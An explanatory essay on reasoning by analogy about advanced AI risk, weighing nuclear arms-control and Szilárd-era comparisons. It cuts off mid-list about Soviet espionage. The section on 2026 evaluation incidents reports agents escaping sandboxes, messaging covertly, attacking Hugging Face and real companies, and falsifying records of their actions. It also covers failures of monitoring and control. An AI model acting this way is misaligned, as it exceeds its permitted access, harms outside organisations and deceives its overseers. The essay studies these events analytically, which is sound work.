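# Is advanced AI risk unprecedented, and what can analogies from nuclear arms control and other fields support?

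## What is an argument by analogy?

An argument by analogy uses a case people know fairly well to draw conclusions about one they know less well. Judges use such arguments to extend old rulings to new disputes, and pharmacologists use them to guess what an untried drug will do. They are also common in the debate over advanced AI, which refers to existing or future AI systems that match or exceed human experts across most intellectual work. Many researchers and the heads of several AI companies think such systems could pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. No technology has yet caused either, so people who want to judge the risk look to the history of other dangers, especially nuclear weapons.

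Claims that the risk has no precedent are just as common. A precedent is a past case similar enough to a present one that its outcome is evidence about what will happen now. Anyone who says AI risk has no precedent, but also argues from the history of arms control, should explain how both can be true.

The comparison reached a wide public in May 2023 with the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. In its single sentence, the signatories call for reducing extinction risk from AI to be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Some came from the fields to which AI was being compared, including Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs.

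Read literally, the sentence is about priorities. It lists three dangers together without claiming that AI behaves like a virus or a bomb, or that a remedy for one would work on another. Stronger comparisons appeared the same day. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) described a risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", and Fortune (2023) described threats "on par with nuclear warfare and global pandemics". In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, said that the world had cooperated successfully to reduce the risk of nuclear war, and called for the same level of effort on AI. The original claim about priorities, the claim about the size of the risk and the suggestion about what works each need different evidence.

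### The parts of the argument

In an argument by analogy, a source case, S, resembles a target case, T, in certain known respects. S has a further feature, Q, so T plausibly has Q too, or something like it. *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), Paul Bartha's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives this form and distinguishes two meanings of "plausibly". The resemblance may raise the probability that T has Q, or it may only make Q worth serious consideration before anyone has tested it. Darwin used the breeding of domestic animals in roughly the second way. He wrote that the comparison made natural selection "in some very slight degree" probable, and so worth testing against the facts. Many disputes about AI comparisons probably start when one person offers an analogy as something to investigate and another takes it as a forecast.

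Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science who wrote on analogy in the 1960s, set out such arguments in two columns, one for each case. Bartha illustrates her method with Thomas Reid's 1785 argument for life on other planets. The Earth goes in the left column and Mars in the right. Both orbit the sun, have at least one moon, turn on an axis and are subject to gravity. The Earth supports life, so perhaps Mars does too. Hesse called the relations across the columns horizontal (the Earth's moon matches the moons of Mars) and the relations within a column vertical (any connection on Earth between having a moon and supporting life). Reid listed many horizontal relations but offered little on the vertical ones, so he had no particular reason to think that moons and rotation have much to do with life.

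In 1921, the economist John Maynard Keynes sorted the same material into three lists. The positive analogy contains known similarities between the two cases, the negative analogy contains known differences, and the neutral analogy contains open points, which are features of the source case that may or may not have a counterpart in the target. Q always begins as an open point, because an arguer who already knew that T had Q would not need the analogy.

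Subtracting the number of differences from the number of similarities is a poor way to judge an analogy, as two examples in Bartha's entry show. The relation "has the same colour as" among swans obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with" among line segments, yet no one would infer that congruent lines gather in groups because swans of one colour do. The similarity is irrelevant to the conclusion. In the second example, an extra similarity makes the conclusion less likely. Biologists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which gives some support to the idea of simple life on Mars. Mars today is freezing, like Antarctica, whereas Mars 3.5 billion years ago was warmer. Present-day Mars therefore resembles Antarctica more closely than ancient Mars does, but it is less likely to have life because it is colder.

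A single relevant similarity can also outweigh many differences. Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the moon, just ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight, and concluded that they were mountaintops lit by the sun, as mountaintops on Earth are at dawn. The Earth and the moon differ in almost every other way, but his argument depended only on light and shadow working the same way in both places.

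Hesse required that the shared features be causally related to Q in the source case, and that no one has shown that the target lacks an essential part of that relation. Bartha thinks this is a little too strict, because a strong correlation can be enough. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin predicted that metal points would attract lightning, based on twelve other properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory. He knew of no causal connection between those properties and attraction to metal points. Bartha instead requires a clear connection in the source case between the known similarities and Q, and reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no known difference that would break it.

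Philosophers still disagree about which resemblances count in an argument by analogy. In *Reasoning by Analogy in Mathematical Practice*, Cangiotti and Nappo (2022) defend Hesse's view against Bartha's in mathematics, where Hesse's approach had looked weakest. But they too require a robust connection that carries over from one domain to the other. One of their examples shows how an analogy can fail without it. A polygon has as many corners as edges. If we match a polygon's corners to a solid's edges, and its edges to the solid's faces, we might expect a solid to have as many edges as faces, but a cube has twelve edges and six faces.

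For treaties, epidemics and technologies, the connection that matters is nearly always a causal link, meaning whatever made certain features of the source case produce the outcome. An analogy from history holds only if that link also exists in the new case, no matter how many other features the two cases share.

### A worked example: arms control

Many people argue, in some form, that because treaties limited the nuclear arsenals of the United States and the Soviet Union, a treaty could limit AI. Most of the entries below come from *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review by a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University.

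| | Nuclear arsenals (source case) | Advanced AI (target case) |
|---|---|---|
| Known similarity | Two great powers competed for the lead | The United States and China compete for the lead |
| Known similarity | The underlying science had civilian and military uses | The same systems have civilian and military uses |
| Known difference | A weapon, built for one purpose | A general-purpose technology, used across most of the economy |
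| Known difference | States controlled the work from early on | Private companies do most of the work |
| Known difference | Warheads and their fuel are physical objects | AI systems are software, though they run on physical chips |
| Open point | Both sides came to see limits as in their interest | Would rival powers come to see limits this way? |
| Open point | Each side could check on the other | Could each side check on the other? |
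| Conclusion | Treaties limited the arsenals | A treaty could limit AI (inferred) |

The differences outnumber the similarities, but the count doesn't determine whether the analogy holds. A row matters only if changing it would affect the conclusion. If nuclear physics had never had a civilian use, the treaties would presumably have been no harder to agree, so that row doesn't matter. A standard objection is that AI is a general-purpose technology and nuclear weapons are not. This is true, but it weakens the analogy only if the difference affects the conclusion. It might, because governments will give up a weapon more readily than something that half their economy runs on, or because a permitted AI system and a forbidden one could look much alike, which would make compliance harder to check.

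Both open points bear on the conclusion, but the last one matters most. Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others comply. Two governments can both want a limit and still refuse to sign if each fears that the other would cheat undetected, so any account of how a wish for restraint became a lasting treaty has to include it. Verification is also where a known difference threatens to break the causal link, because inspectors can count missiles and measure nuclear material, but software has nothing comparable to count. Hatz found that researchers disagree about how much this matters. Several think AI is too diffuse and changes too quickly to monitor well. Baker argues in a 2023 study of arms control verification that inspectors might reduce the difficulty to a level that nuclear treaties have coped with, provided they concentrate on the chips. Two people could agree on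 every other row of the table and still reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about verification.

The table also makes the argument look slightly stronger than it is. Authors most often justify the comparison by citing great potential for harm, but the table does not list this among the known similarities because people disagree about whether AI has it. After Hiroshima, no government doubted what an atomic bomb could do. Whether AI could cause the harm that the 2023 signatories had in mind is still an open question, though speakers on both sides tend to treat it as settled.

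### What people use analogies for

So far the analogy has been used only to predict that what happened in one case may well happen in another. People also compare cases for other reasons, and the reason affects how similar the cases must be.

Hesse recognised persuasion as a separate purpose of analogy. In *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, Ratti and Zuchowski (2026) recall her example of the old comparison of a state to a father, which people use to argue for moral conclusions about citizens. The Center's press release uses analogy in this way when it sets present worries about AI next to J. Robert Oppenheimer's memory of the first atomic test. The passage is meant to convey gravity, not to establish a causal link.

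Ratti and Zuchowski add a purpose they call generative, in which the analogy supplies a way of working. In the 1950s the physicist George Gamow treated the relation between DNA and proteins as a code-breaking problem, in which a text in a four-letter alphabet (the DNA bases) had to be translated into a twenty-letter one (the amino acids). The comparison gave biologists no direct information about molecules, but it led them to test coding schemes on the best computers of the time. Ratti and Zuchowski see a similar use for an analogy between medicine and machine learning. Doctors have good reason to prescribe many drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because controlled trials have shown that the drugs work. Machine learning systems are opaque in a comparable way, so perhaps comparable trials could establish when to rely on them.

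The closest equivalent to this in policy is using an existing institution as a template. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders proposed an international body for AI along the lines of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes. Anyone who borrows an institution is predicting that it will do in its new setting what it did in the old one, and such predictions fail when the two settings differ in a way that matters. Borrowed scientific methods fail for the same reason. In the 1860s, Lord Kelvin and others tried to study atoms as if they were vortices in a fluid, but the methods led nowhere because atoms have an inner structure that vortices lack.

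Hatz studied how researchers use the nuclear comparison. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language work that draws lessons for AI from nuclear history, and kept 43 pieces. They cover four areas: the early years of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Some researchers want a template, but Hatz also found three other uses of the comparison. Researchers borrow concepts, as when Hendrycks and colleagues adapt mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which no country makes a bid for superintelligent AI because its rivals could sabotage the attempt. They also look for warnings, and they widen the range of options under discussion by recalling how bold some proposals of the 1940s were.

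This leads to Hatz's central claim, which answers the usual objection to the nuclear comparison, that the two technologies differ too much. She argues that the objection counts against using the comparison as a template but has little effect on the other three uses, because they benefit from some common ground but don't depend on close similarity. For warnings, she thinks the insight comes from the differences.

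Her selection criteria somewhat favour this conclusion. A work had to engage seriously with a nuclear case or theory and make recommendations about AI, so her sample would probably have excluded an author who studied the comparison and decided that nothing useful followed from it. Her review of 43 works can show what people who found the comparison worth making use it for, but it is weaker evidence that they were right to use it.

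Nuclear weapons are also only one source case among many. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a catalogue by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, lists 55 analogies for AI, grouped by whether they concern what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for, or what side effects it has. They include brains, aliens, slaves, stochastic parrots and environmental pollutants. The catalogue places nuclear weapons under AI as a "critical strategic asset", a frame that leads officials to think about arms races and proliferation. Comparing AI to electricity leads them to think about industry and inequality instead. International lawyers have compared autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals used in war, and each comparison has different consequences for whether the weapons are legal.

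Maas holds that an analogy cannot, in some sense, be wrong, only more tenuous or less suited to a purpose. He advises asking which features a comparison highlights, which it hides, and what other comparisons were available. This seems right as a rule for frames, since metaphors can shift opinions and a frame that hides the main problem does harm even if it is accurate. The rule does not carry over to predictions, which can be false. For example, someone might argue that because inspections prevented cheating on nuclear treaties, they would also prevent cheating on an AI treaty.

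### Does a warning need similarity?

Hatz's claim is easiest to test on warnings, because a warning has the same three-line form as a hopeful analogy, with a failure in place of Q. Her main example is the Baruch Plan, which the United States put to the United Nations in 1946. The plan would have required nations to hand nuclear technology to an international organisation with a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union refused. Boudreaux and colleagues, one of the groups Hatz reviews, conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They warn that an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead will look just as unfair to its rivals.

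This advice is sensible, but it depends on why the plan failed. Zaidi and Dafoe, whom Hatz also reviews, give a longer list of reasons, which includes growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy, and political manoeuvring inside the United States. If the plan failed mainly because it would have frozen an American lead, designers of an AI treaty should avoid freezing anyone's lead. But the main cause may have been that the two powers already distrusted each other too deeply to accept any plan. In that case, a fairer draft would also have failed, and the lesson for AI is about timing or trust. Each lesson applies to AI only if the cause behind it is present again.

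The philosopher Toby Ord's warning about secrecy works the same way. Soviet spies got through the security of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Ord infers that AI developers should not rely on secrecy to keep their rivals so far behind that they can leave safety research until just before they build very powerful systems. He argues that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the key ideas would leak at about the same rate. His argument depends heavily on AI laboratories resembling Los Alamos in how fast their ideas get out, but not on AI resembling a bomb.

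Another kind of lesson in Hatz's review fits her claim better. Sometimes a researcher examines a nuclear policy that worked and concludes that it would not work for AI, as many have done with proposals to copy the IAEA. The lesson then does come from the difference between the cases. But the researcher still has to know why the policy worked and show that AI lacks that condition, which takes more than a general remark that software is unlike uranium. So Hatz is right that a warning can do without close overall similarity, but the researcher must find the causal link in the old case and show whether it is present in the new one.

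Concepts do better on this test. An analyst can use the concept of mutual assured destruction to ask whether each of two rivals could still ruin the other after being struck first, and the question is useful even when the answer is no. Hendrycks and colleagues go further and suggest that the threat of sabotage could deter a country from racing ahead. That is a prediction, and whether it is correct depends on facts about AI, such as whether a rival would notice the country's attempt in time to stop it.

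An analogy needs the least resemblance between cases when it is used only to widen the range of options considered. Niels Bohr proposed international control of atomic energy to Churchill and Roosevelt, and an official American report then recommended it, so serious people have entertained ideas of this size. Emery-Xu and colleagues have revived the idea for AI on that basis. An argument that governments would listen again depends on similar causes being present for AI. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the proposals of the 1940s got a hearing because of the atomic bomb's spectacular impact and a widespread sense of international crisis.

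## In what sense is advanced AI risk unprecedented?

People who call the risk from advanced AI unprecedented can mean at least four things. Some mean that the outcome, human extinction or a permanent loss on that scale, has never occurred. Others mean that no earlier technology could pursue goals and outperform the people who made it. A third claim is that no institution has ever governed such a technology. A fourth is that the debate is new because scientists have never before warned of a catastrophe that nobody had seen. One of these claims can be true while the others are false. For example, a large enough asteroid would produce an unprecedented outcome without any new technology, and a technology unlike any other might be harmless.

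### The outcome has never occurred

The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich points out in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed the world the horrors of nuclear war, and that no similar testimony exists for an existential threat from AI. The contrast is real but smaller than it looks, because a nuclear war that ends civilisation has never occurred either, and people who fear one are extrapolating from two ruined cities, weapons tests and climate models.

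The absence of any past human extinction is less reassuring than a sceptic might think. *Homo sapiens* has survived for roughly 300,000 years, through ice ages and plagues, but nobody could have lived to observe the species' extinction. Anyone who checks the record will therefore find no human extinction, whether the species has been safe all along or very lucky. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect, because the conditions for making the observation rule out some of the results in advance.

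Suppose a species like ours has either a 10% or a 90% chance of dying out before it can write its own history, and someone initially considers the two equally likely. If survival counts like any other evidence, finding humanity alive raises the probability of the safer hypothesis from 50% to 90%, because survival is nine times as likely under that hypothesis. But anyone able to ask whether humanity has survived will find that it has. If the evidence is only that a living observer sees no human extinction in the record, that observation is certain under both hypotheses, so the probability stays at 50%.

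Philosophers disagree about which calculation is right. A prisoner who survives a firing squad because all fifty marksmen miss could not have observed the alternative, yet he would be right to suspect that they missed on purpose. By that reasoning, survival counts fully as evidence. Someone unsure which calculation is right should end up between 50% and 90%, so the clean record is some evidence of safety, but less than it seems.

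The effect is strongest for disasters that leave no survivors. A plague that killed a third of the world would leave plenty of people to record it, so the frequency of such events is much closer to ordinary evidence. There is also a simpler reason to discount the record for AI, since advanced AI did not exist in any of those 300,000 years. Humanity's long survival is some evidence about the risk from asteroids and volcanoes, but almost none, reassuring or alarming, about the risk from AI.

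Extinction is not unprecedented if the comparison extends beyond humans. Species die out regularly, and humans have caused many of the recent extinctions, often without meaning to. Some writers start from this precedent in what they call the second species argument, that humanity could lose its position as the most powerful species on Earth by building something more capable than itself. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, which presents an interactive model of the problem, lists this among the arguments that draw on outside comparisons. Greater intelligence gave humans the means to harm other species, but they did most of the damage because they wanted land and food that those species also needed. The analogy therefore holds only if AI systems would pursue aims that conflict with human survival.

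### A technology that pursues goals and outperforms its makers

The main reason for thinking that advanced AI would be a new kind of danger is that it could work out that its operators plan to switch it off and then act to prevent them, which a nuclear reactor cannot do. In a 2022 report on which the article's model is based, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines the systems he is worried about as those that have advanced capabilities, can make and carry out plans, and understand their strategic situation, including what people might do to them.

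In the model, these features lead to catastrophe only if several further conditions hold. Such systems must be feasible to build, and people must have strong incentives to build them. Systems that do not seek power in unintended ways must be much harder to build than systems that do seek it but still look useful. People must deploy the dangerous ones anyway. Those systems must be capable of causing a global catastrophe, humans must fail to stop them from taking over completely, and the systems must then destroy or drastically curtail humanity's potential.

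Nobody has built a system before that pursues goals, outperforms its designers at most intellectual work, and acts in a world with no fixed list of moves. Older machines have some of these features. A guided missile pursues a target, and a pocket calculator outperforms its designers at arithmetic. Game-playing programs have long combined the two. According to *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, AlphaZero, which DeepMind had built to play Go, learned chess and reached world-champion level within a day, then did the same at the Japanese game of shogi. It pursued winning and was better at it than anyone at DeepMind, but the only actions available to it were moves in the game it was playing.

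People disagree about whether this would break the pattern of earlier technologies. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued that people should think of AI as a normal technology. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change, replied with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The reply argues against six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that AI progress has strict speed limits, and that people can manage the risk by controlling AI systems without first giving them the right aims.

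A related dispute is over the singularity hypothesis, which holds that an AI system will repeatedly improve itself, getting better at doing so each time, until it is far more intelligent than people. The philosopher David Thorstad challenges this in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, which Harris summarises. If Thorstad is right, society would have more time to notice and correct problems, but the technology would still be new. A system that overtook human experts would differ from a steam engine in the same way whether it took four years or forty.

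### Can the claim that AI is different be tested?

A system that matches human experts across most intellectual work is unprecedented by definition, so the claim of novelty is easy to defend but also to abuse. The 2026 essay *But AI is different* argues that the whole case for extreme risk depends on this claim. When a sceptic cites a historical pattern, such as the slow spread of past technologies or the poor record of predictions of doom, the defender replies by imagining an AI system so capable that the pattern no longer applies. The essay calls the premise self-sealing because the same reply works against any base rate (how often something happened in past cases).

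According to the essay, the defence has three parts. The first is that superintelligence falls outside every sample of past events, so none of them can serve as evidence about it. The second is that enough intelligence can overcome any obstacle, which rules out objections based on bottlenecks. The third is that nobody has specified the future system in detail, so it can differ from past technologies in whatever respect the argument needs. The behaviour of present systems cannot refute a claim about future ones either. According to the essay, this explains how people with the same facts can give probabilities of catastrophe as far apart as 0.01 and 0.5.

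It also borrows an argument from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that predicting the effects of a system that does not yet exist, by deduction alone, should be even harder than explaining the past. Historians with full archives still disagree about what ended slavery, and economists about how much the internet added to GDP.

The charge of self-sealing is fair against people who dismiss every comparison on the same grounds, but less so against those who explain why a particular comparison fails. For example, electricity, television and telephones never did all human intellectual work, but that is weak evidence that AI won't, because they had no means of doing it. They carried information or power to people, who did the thinking. AI systems do some of the thinking themselves, which gives them a plausible way to do more of it. The history of those earlier technologies may still be a good guide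 to how quickly businesses will adopt AI, because adoption still depends on budgets, training and habits.

A claim that AI risk is different should therefore name the mechanism that makes a particular comparison fail, and it counts only against that comparison. The mechanism here shows only how machines might come to do all intellectual work, which is less than some people want it to prove. Catastrophe would require several more steps, each with its own mechanism.

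Patel's point about history is a reason to distrust both deductive arguments for doom and reassurance drawn from past cases. If nobody can say with confidence why slavery ended, nobody can be very confident about which past cases resemble the present one, or what a base rate drawn from them measures.

People usually still make forecasts when they lack an exact precedent. Governments estimate the effects of programmes that nobody has tried, and investors put money into new kinds of business. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* makes this comparison, though it also says that the difficulty in those cases "pales in comparison" with forecasting artificial general intelligence. Economists can estimate the effects of a new tax credit from how people responded to earlier ones, but some parts of the AI case have no such precedent.

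The article splits the question into parts anyway, an approach that had worked in a dispute over how to decommission oil platforms off the coast of Santa Barbara. After decades of deadlock, a shared model of the assumptions and options helped 20 of 22 organisations agree on a plan. This shows that a model can help people agree, but not that its forecasts are accurate.

On AI, the same approach has not produced close agreement. When reviewers put their own numbers into Carlsmith's steps in 2022, the median estimate for an existential catastrophe was 9.15%, but the answers varied enormously, and a curve fitted to them puts about a tenth of experts above 17%. According to the article, two AI experts may give 15% and 80% for the same question, while meteorologists seldom differ so much about rain. The advantage of the method is that it lets people check separate claims against evidence. For instance,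 people can observe whether AI systems act outside the limits their developers set.

### What happened in the tests of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, an evaluation in which an AI agent (a model that uses a computer to carry out a task over many steps) has to exploit a weakness in software and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, and relied on isolated virtual computers to contain them. The agents still got onto the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's August technical report, they obtained production credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

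OpenAI invited researchers working for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to examine what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days at OpenAI's premises. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had found a way to leave one another messages. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack.

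Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how their automated scorer worked. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the weakness they were supposed to exploit could not be exploited. They had found another way to work out the flags, but believed the scorer would reject a flag obtained improperly. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives more prominence to the agents' search for solutions online, but it too reports that they carried on after they had the flags. OpenAI's version of the scorer never made the check they were worried about, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

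This is hard to describe as a simple misunderstanding of the rules. Of the 533 agents already active on the message board when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised in their written reasoning that the activity was unethical and outside their task. The agents who joined said it would help the shared research into cheating and help their "peers". A few declined, and one wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical".

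Signs of trouble began in May, when agents in training started leaving notes for one another. In late June, staff traced a monitoring alert to agents using a message board, but the staff on call advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the Hugging Face break-in until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

That disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations in six of 141,006 test runs. The cause was different this time, because the prompt told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open. The models attacked real systems believing they were part of the exercise.

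The three models involved responded differently when signs appeared that the targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, and continued the attack.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. It had reasoned that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation.
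- An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

Anthropic notes that the most recent model behaved best, but cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. It found no sign that any of the models was pursuing its own goal. Anthropic's later update, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), added a fourth case from January that the first search had missed. A wider scan of roughly 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

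The incident at OpenAI is the stronger evidence about unauthorised action. Nobody told those agents that Hugging Face was a legitimate target, and they had to defeat OpenAI's controls to reach it. Most of the behaviour at Anthropic is what one would expect from a capable system given false information, although that does not excuse Opus 4.7 for continuing. Together the cases show that AI agents can do real harm that no human directed, sometimes after noting that they should not. Before 2026, arguments for that possibility relied much more on thought experiments and comparisons with other technologies. The cases also partly answer the charge of self-sealing, because if thousands of capable agents with impossible tasks had given up, that would have counted against the people who expected trouble.

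The evidence about catastrophe is much weaker. In terms of Carlsmith's steps, the incidents bear on whether developers will build and run systems that act against their intentions. They provide little evidence about whether such systems could cause a global catastrophe, and less about whether one could take over permanently. The agents were trying to pass a test, and much of their activity stopped when their runs ended. Wijk and colleagues agreed not to investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how the behaviour had arisen in training.

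The evidence is mixed on whether people could contain such a system. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. But agents then turned back to OpenAI's networks, and on 19 July, the day a security alert prompted OpenAI to investigate, they gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI says the monitoring it had in place by August would have caught the activity more than a day before the breach. It also found that its standard ChatGPT setup can reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure in such tests by a factor of more than 100. Both results are encouraging, but they come from OpenAI's own tests after the event, and the safeguards were not running when the agents broke out.

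OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" about the loss of human control. Anyone who thought AI agents would stay within their instructions unless a person misused them should now change their mind. The incident gives people who already thought catastrophe likely less reason to change their view, because most accounts of how catastrophe would happen included early incidents of roughly this kind, as did many accounts in which developers learn from such incidents and catastrophe never happens.

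### No institution has governed such a technology

Governments have been building international institutions around new technologies since at least 1865, when the telegraph led to the founding of the International Telegraph Union. Röhrlich traces this history through civil aviation, outer space, stem cells and the internet. None of these had a governing body when it was new. The International Atomic Energy Agency was founded in 1957, twelve years after Hiroshima, and some of the people who shaped the early nuclear order doubted that they could stop nuclear weapons from spreading at all. Röhrlich thinks the future of nuclear energy looked as uncertain to them as the future of AI does to policymakers now. Lawmakers have already begun to regulate AI, and the European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024.

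The lack of a mature institution to govern AI is a normal stage in the history of a technology. A stronger claim is that AI can itself falsify the evidence inspectors rely on. Earlier inspectors had to deal with dishonest operators, but technologies such as telegraph lines and reactors did not alter evidence by themselves. Many of the agents at OpenAI researched ways of falsifying the records of their own actions, and Wijk and colleagues found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. Because they had far too much material to read, they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

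Other obstacles are more familiar. OpenAI set the dates, agreed to the seven questions that the outside investigators could examine, and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators wrote that they were aware while editing that they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, but they stood by their conclusions. Anthropic had even more control over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), because it could veto publication. It removed nothing, and METR says that no conclusions changed.

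The terms on which outside evaluators get access to AI models have started to loosen. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes an arrangement, announced in October 2026, that gives six METR employees equipment, office space and access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. They can publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions. An agreement like this makes outside scrutiny of one company more informative, but Anthropic granted the access voluntarily, and the agreement doesn't bind any other developer.

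## Have experts warned of unseen catastrophes before?

Since at least the 1930s, scientists have warned of catastrophes that nobody had yet seen, so the debate about AI is not the first of its kind. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) treats the risk from AI as essentially like that from any powerful technology, and says AI would not be the first existential threat. It also cites a comparison with the 1975 Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering, where scientists faced risks that were similarly new and hard to reason about. The earlier cases don't settle whether the present warnings are right, but they show what evidence people had, who believed the warnings, and whether acting early helped.

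### Szilárd's campaign for secrecy

The closest match is Leó Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist who fled Nazi Germany for London, where he thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A neutron striking an atom might release two more neutrons, which would strike other atoms in turn, multiplying the energy released. He patented the idea in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, warning that it might lead to bombs thousands of times more powerful than existing ones. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. According to Weart's 1976 history *Scientists with a secret*, which draws on the physicists' own papers, leading British physicists thought the chain reaction unworkable and suspected that Szilárd wanted to make money from his patent.

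They had good reason to doubt the physics, because nobody knew of a reaction that behaved as Szilárd needed. The historian Alex Wellerstein says in Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* that Szilárd wanted to start his search with iridium, 15 places from uranium in the periodic table. By December 1938 Szilárd had given up. In his reminiscences, published in *The Intellectual Migration*, he recalls asking the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work. That month, chemists in Germany discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms by neutrons. Szilárd heard the news in January and reinstated the patent.

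Physicists then disagreed about what caution required. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, called a chain reaction a remote possibility, by which he meant about 10%. His colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10% is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". Szilárd thought that he and Fermi were both trying to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing down an unlikely result, while he took it to mean taking precautions as though it would happen. People often disagree about AI risk in the same way.

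In March 1939, Szilárd and Walter Zinn confirmed that fission releases neutrons. Szilárd later wrote that he had little doubt the world was "headed for grief" (quoted in OSTI's *Leo Szilard*). Szilárd's and Fermi's groups sent their results to a journal but asked it to delay printing them. Physicists in Washington promised to withhold future papers, prominent British scientists offered support, and Niels Bohr agreed to cooperate in Denmark. The main group that had not yet agreed was Frédéric Joliot's in Paris.

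Joliot refused, and Weart found several reasons why. The French team believed in open science and expected rivals to publish first, which might cost them funding for nuclear power. They also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact proposed, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. A mistaken news release had led them to think the main result was already public in America. On 22 April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). The paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

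A second attempt, in 1940, worked better. Szilárd withheld a paper on reactors. Fermi reluctantly kept quiet about how few neutrons carbon absorbs, a property that made carbon suitable for reactors. Louis Turner of Princeton held back a paper on what became the plutonium route to a bomb. In June two Berkeley physicists published a related result, and the protests that followed helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, persuade journal editors to send him fission papers before printing them. His plan protected authors' claims to priority by recording each paper's original date. Within weeks his committee controlled everything that American journals published on fission, with no government involvement.

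It is less clear how much the secrecy achieved. German physicists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, so they turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart therefore thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might have changed the course of the war. But Ord (2022) notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that Soviet physicists published accurate measurements for graphite, a form of carbon, in a prominent journal, and the Germans appear not to have noticed. He also reports that scientists in the German programme understood plutonium's potential by July 1940, so withholding Turner's paper did not keep the idea from them for long.

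MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises a case study of Szilárd that Katja Grace wrote for MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk. The case study concludes that Szilárd probably slowed the German project somewhat, but that this may not have mattered because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons. MIRI says nobody had separately vetted these conclusions.

Szilárd also drafted the letter about the bomb that Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939. Wellerstein doubts that it changed much, because the resulting committee did little and the decisive push came from British scientists in 1941. The fear behind the letter did matter, since many scientists joined the British and American programmes to get the bomb before Germany. Germany never came close, and Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing if he had known this. Ord still thinks racing was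 reasonable given what the scientists knew. But Szilárd was right about the physics and the fear he shared still helped produce the weapon, so a correct warning may not make people safer.

### How the Manhattan Project's secrets leaked

The American government later took over from the physicists and imposed military secrecy on the bomb programme. Soviet spies got through anyway. Ord lists what they obtained and when:

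- In September 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, passed on a summary of the British study that showed a bomb was practical. The Soviets had it at about the same time as American scientists.
- By March 1943 they had learned that reactors could make plutonium for a bomb.
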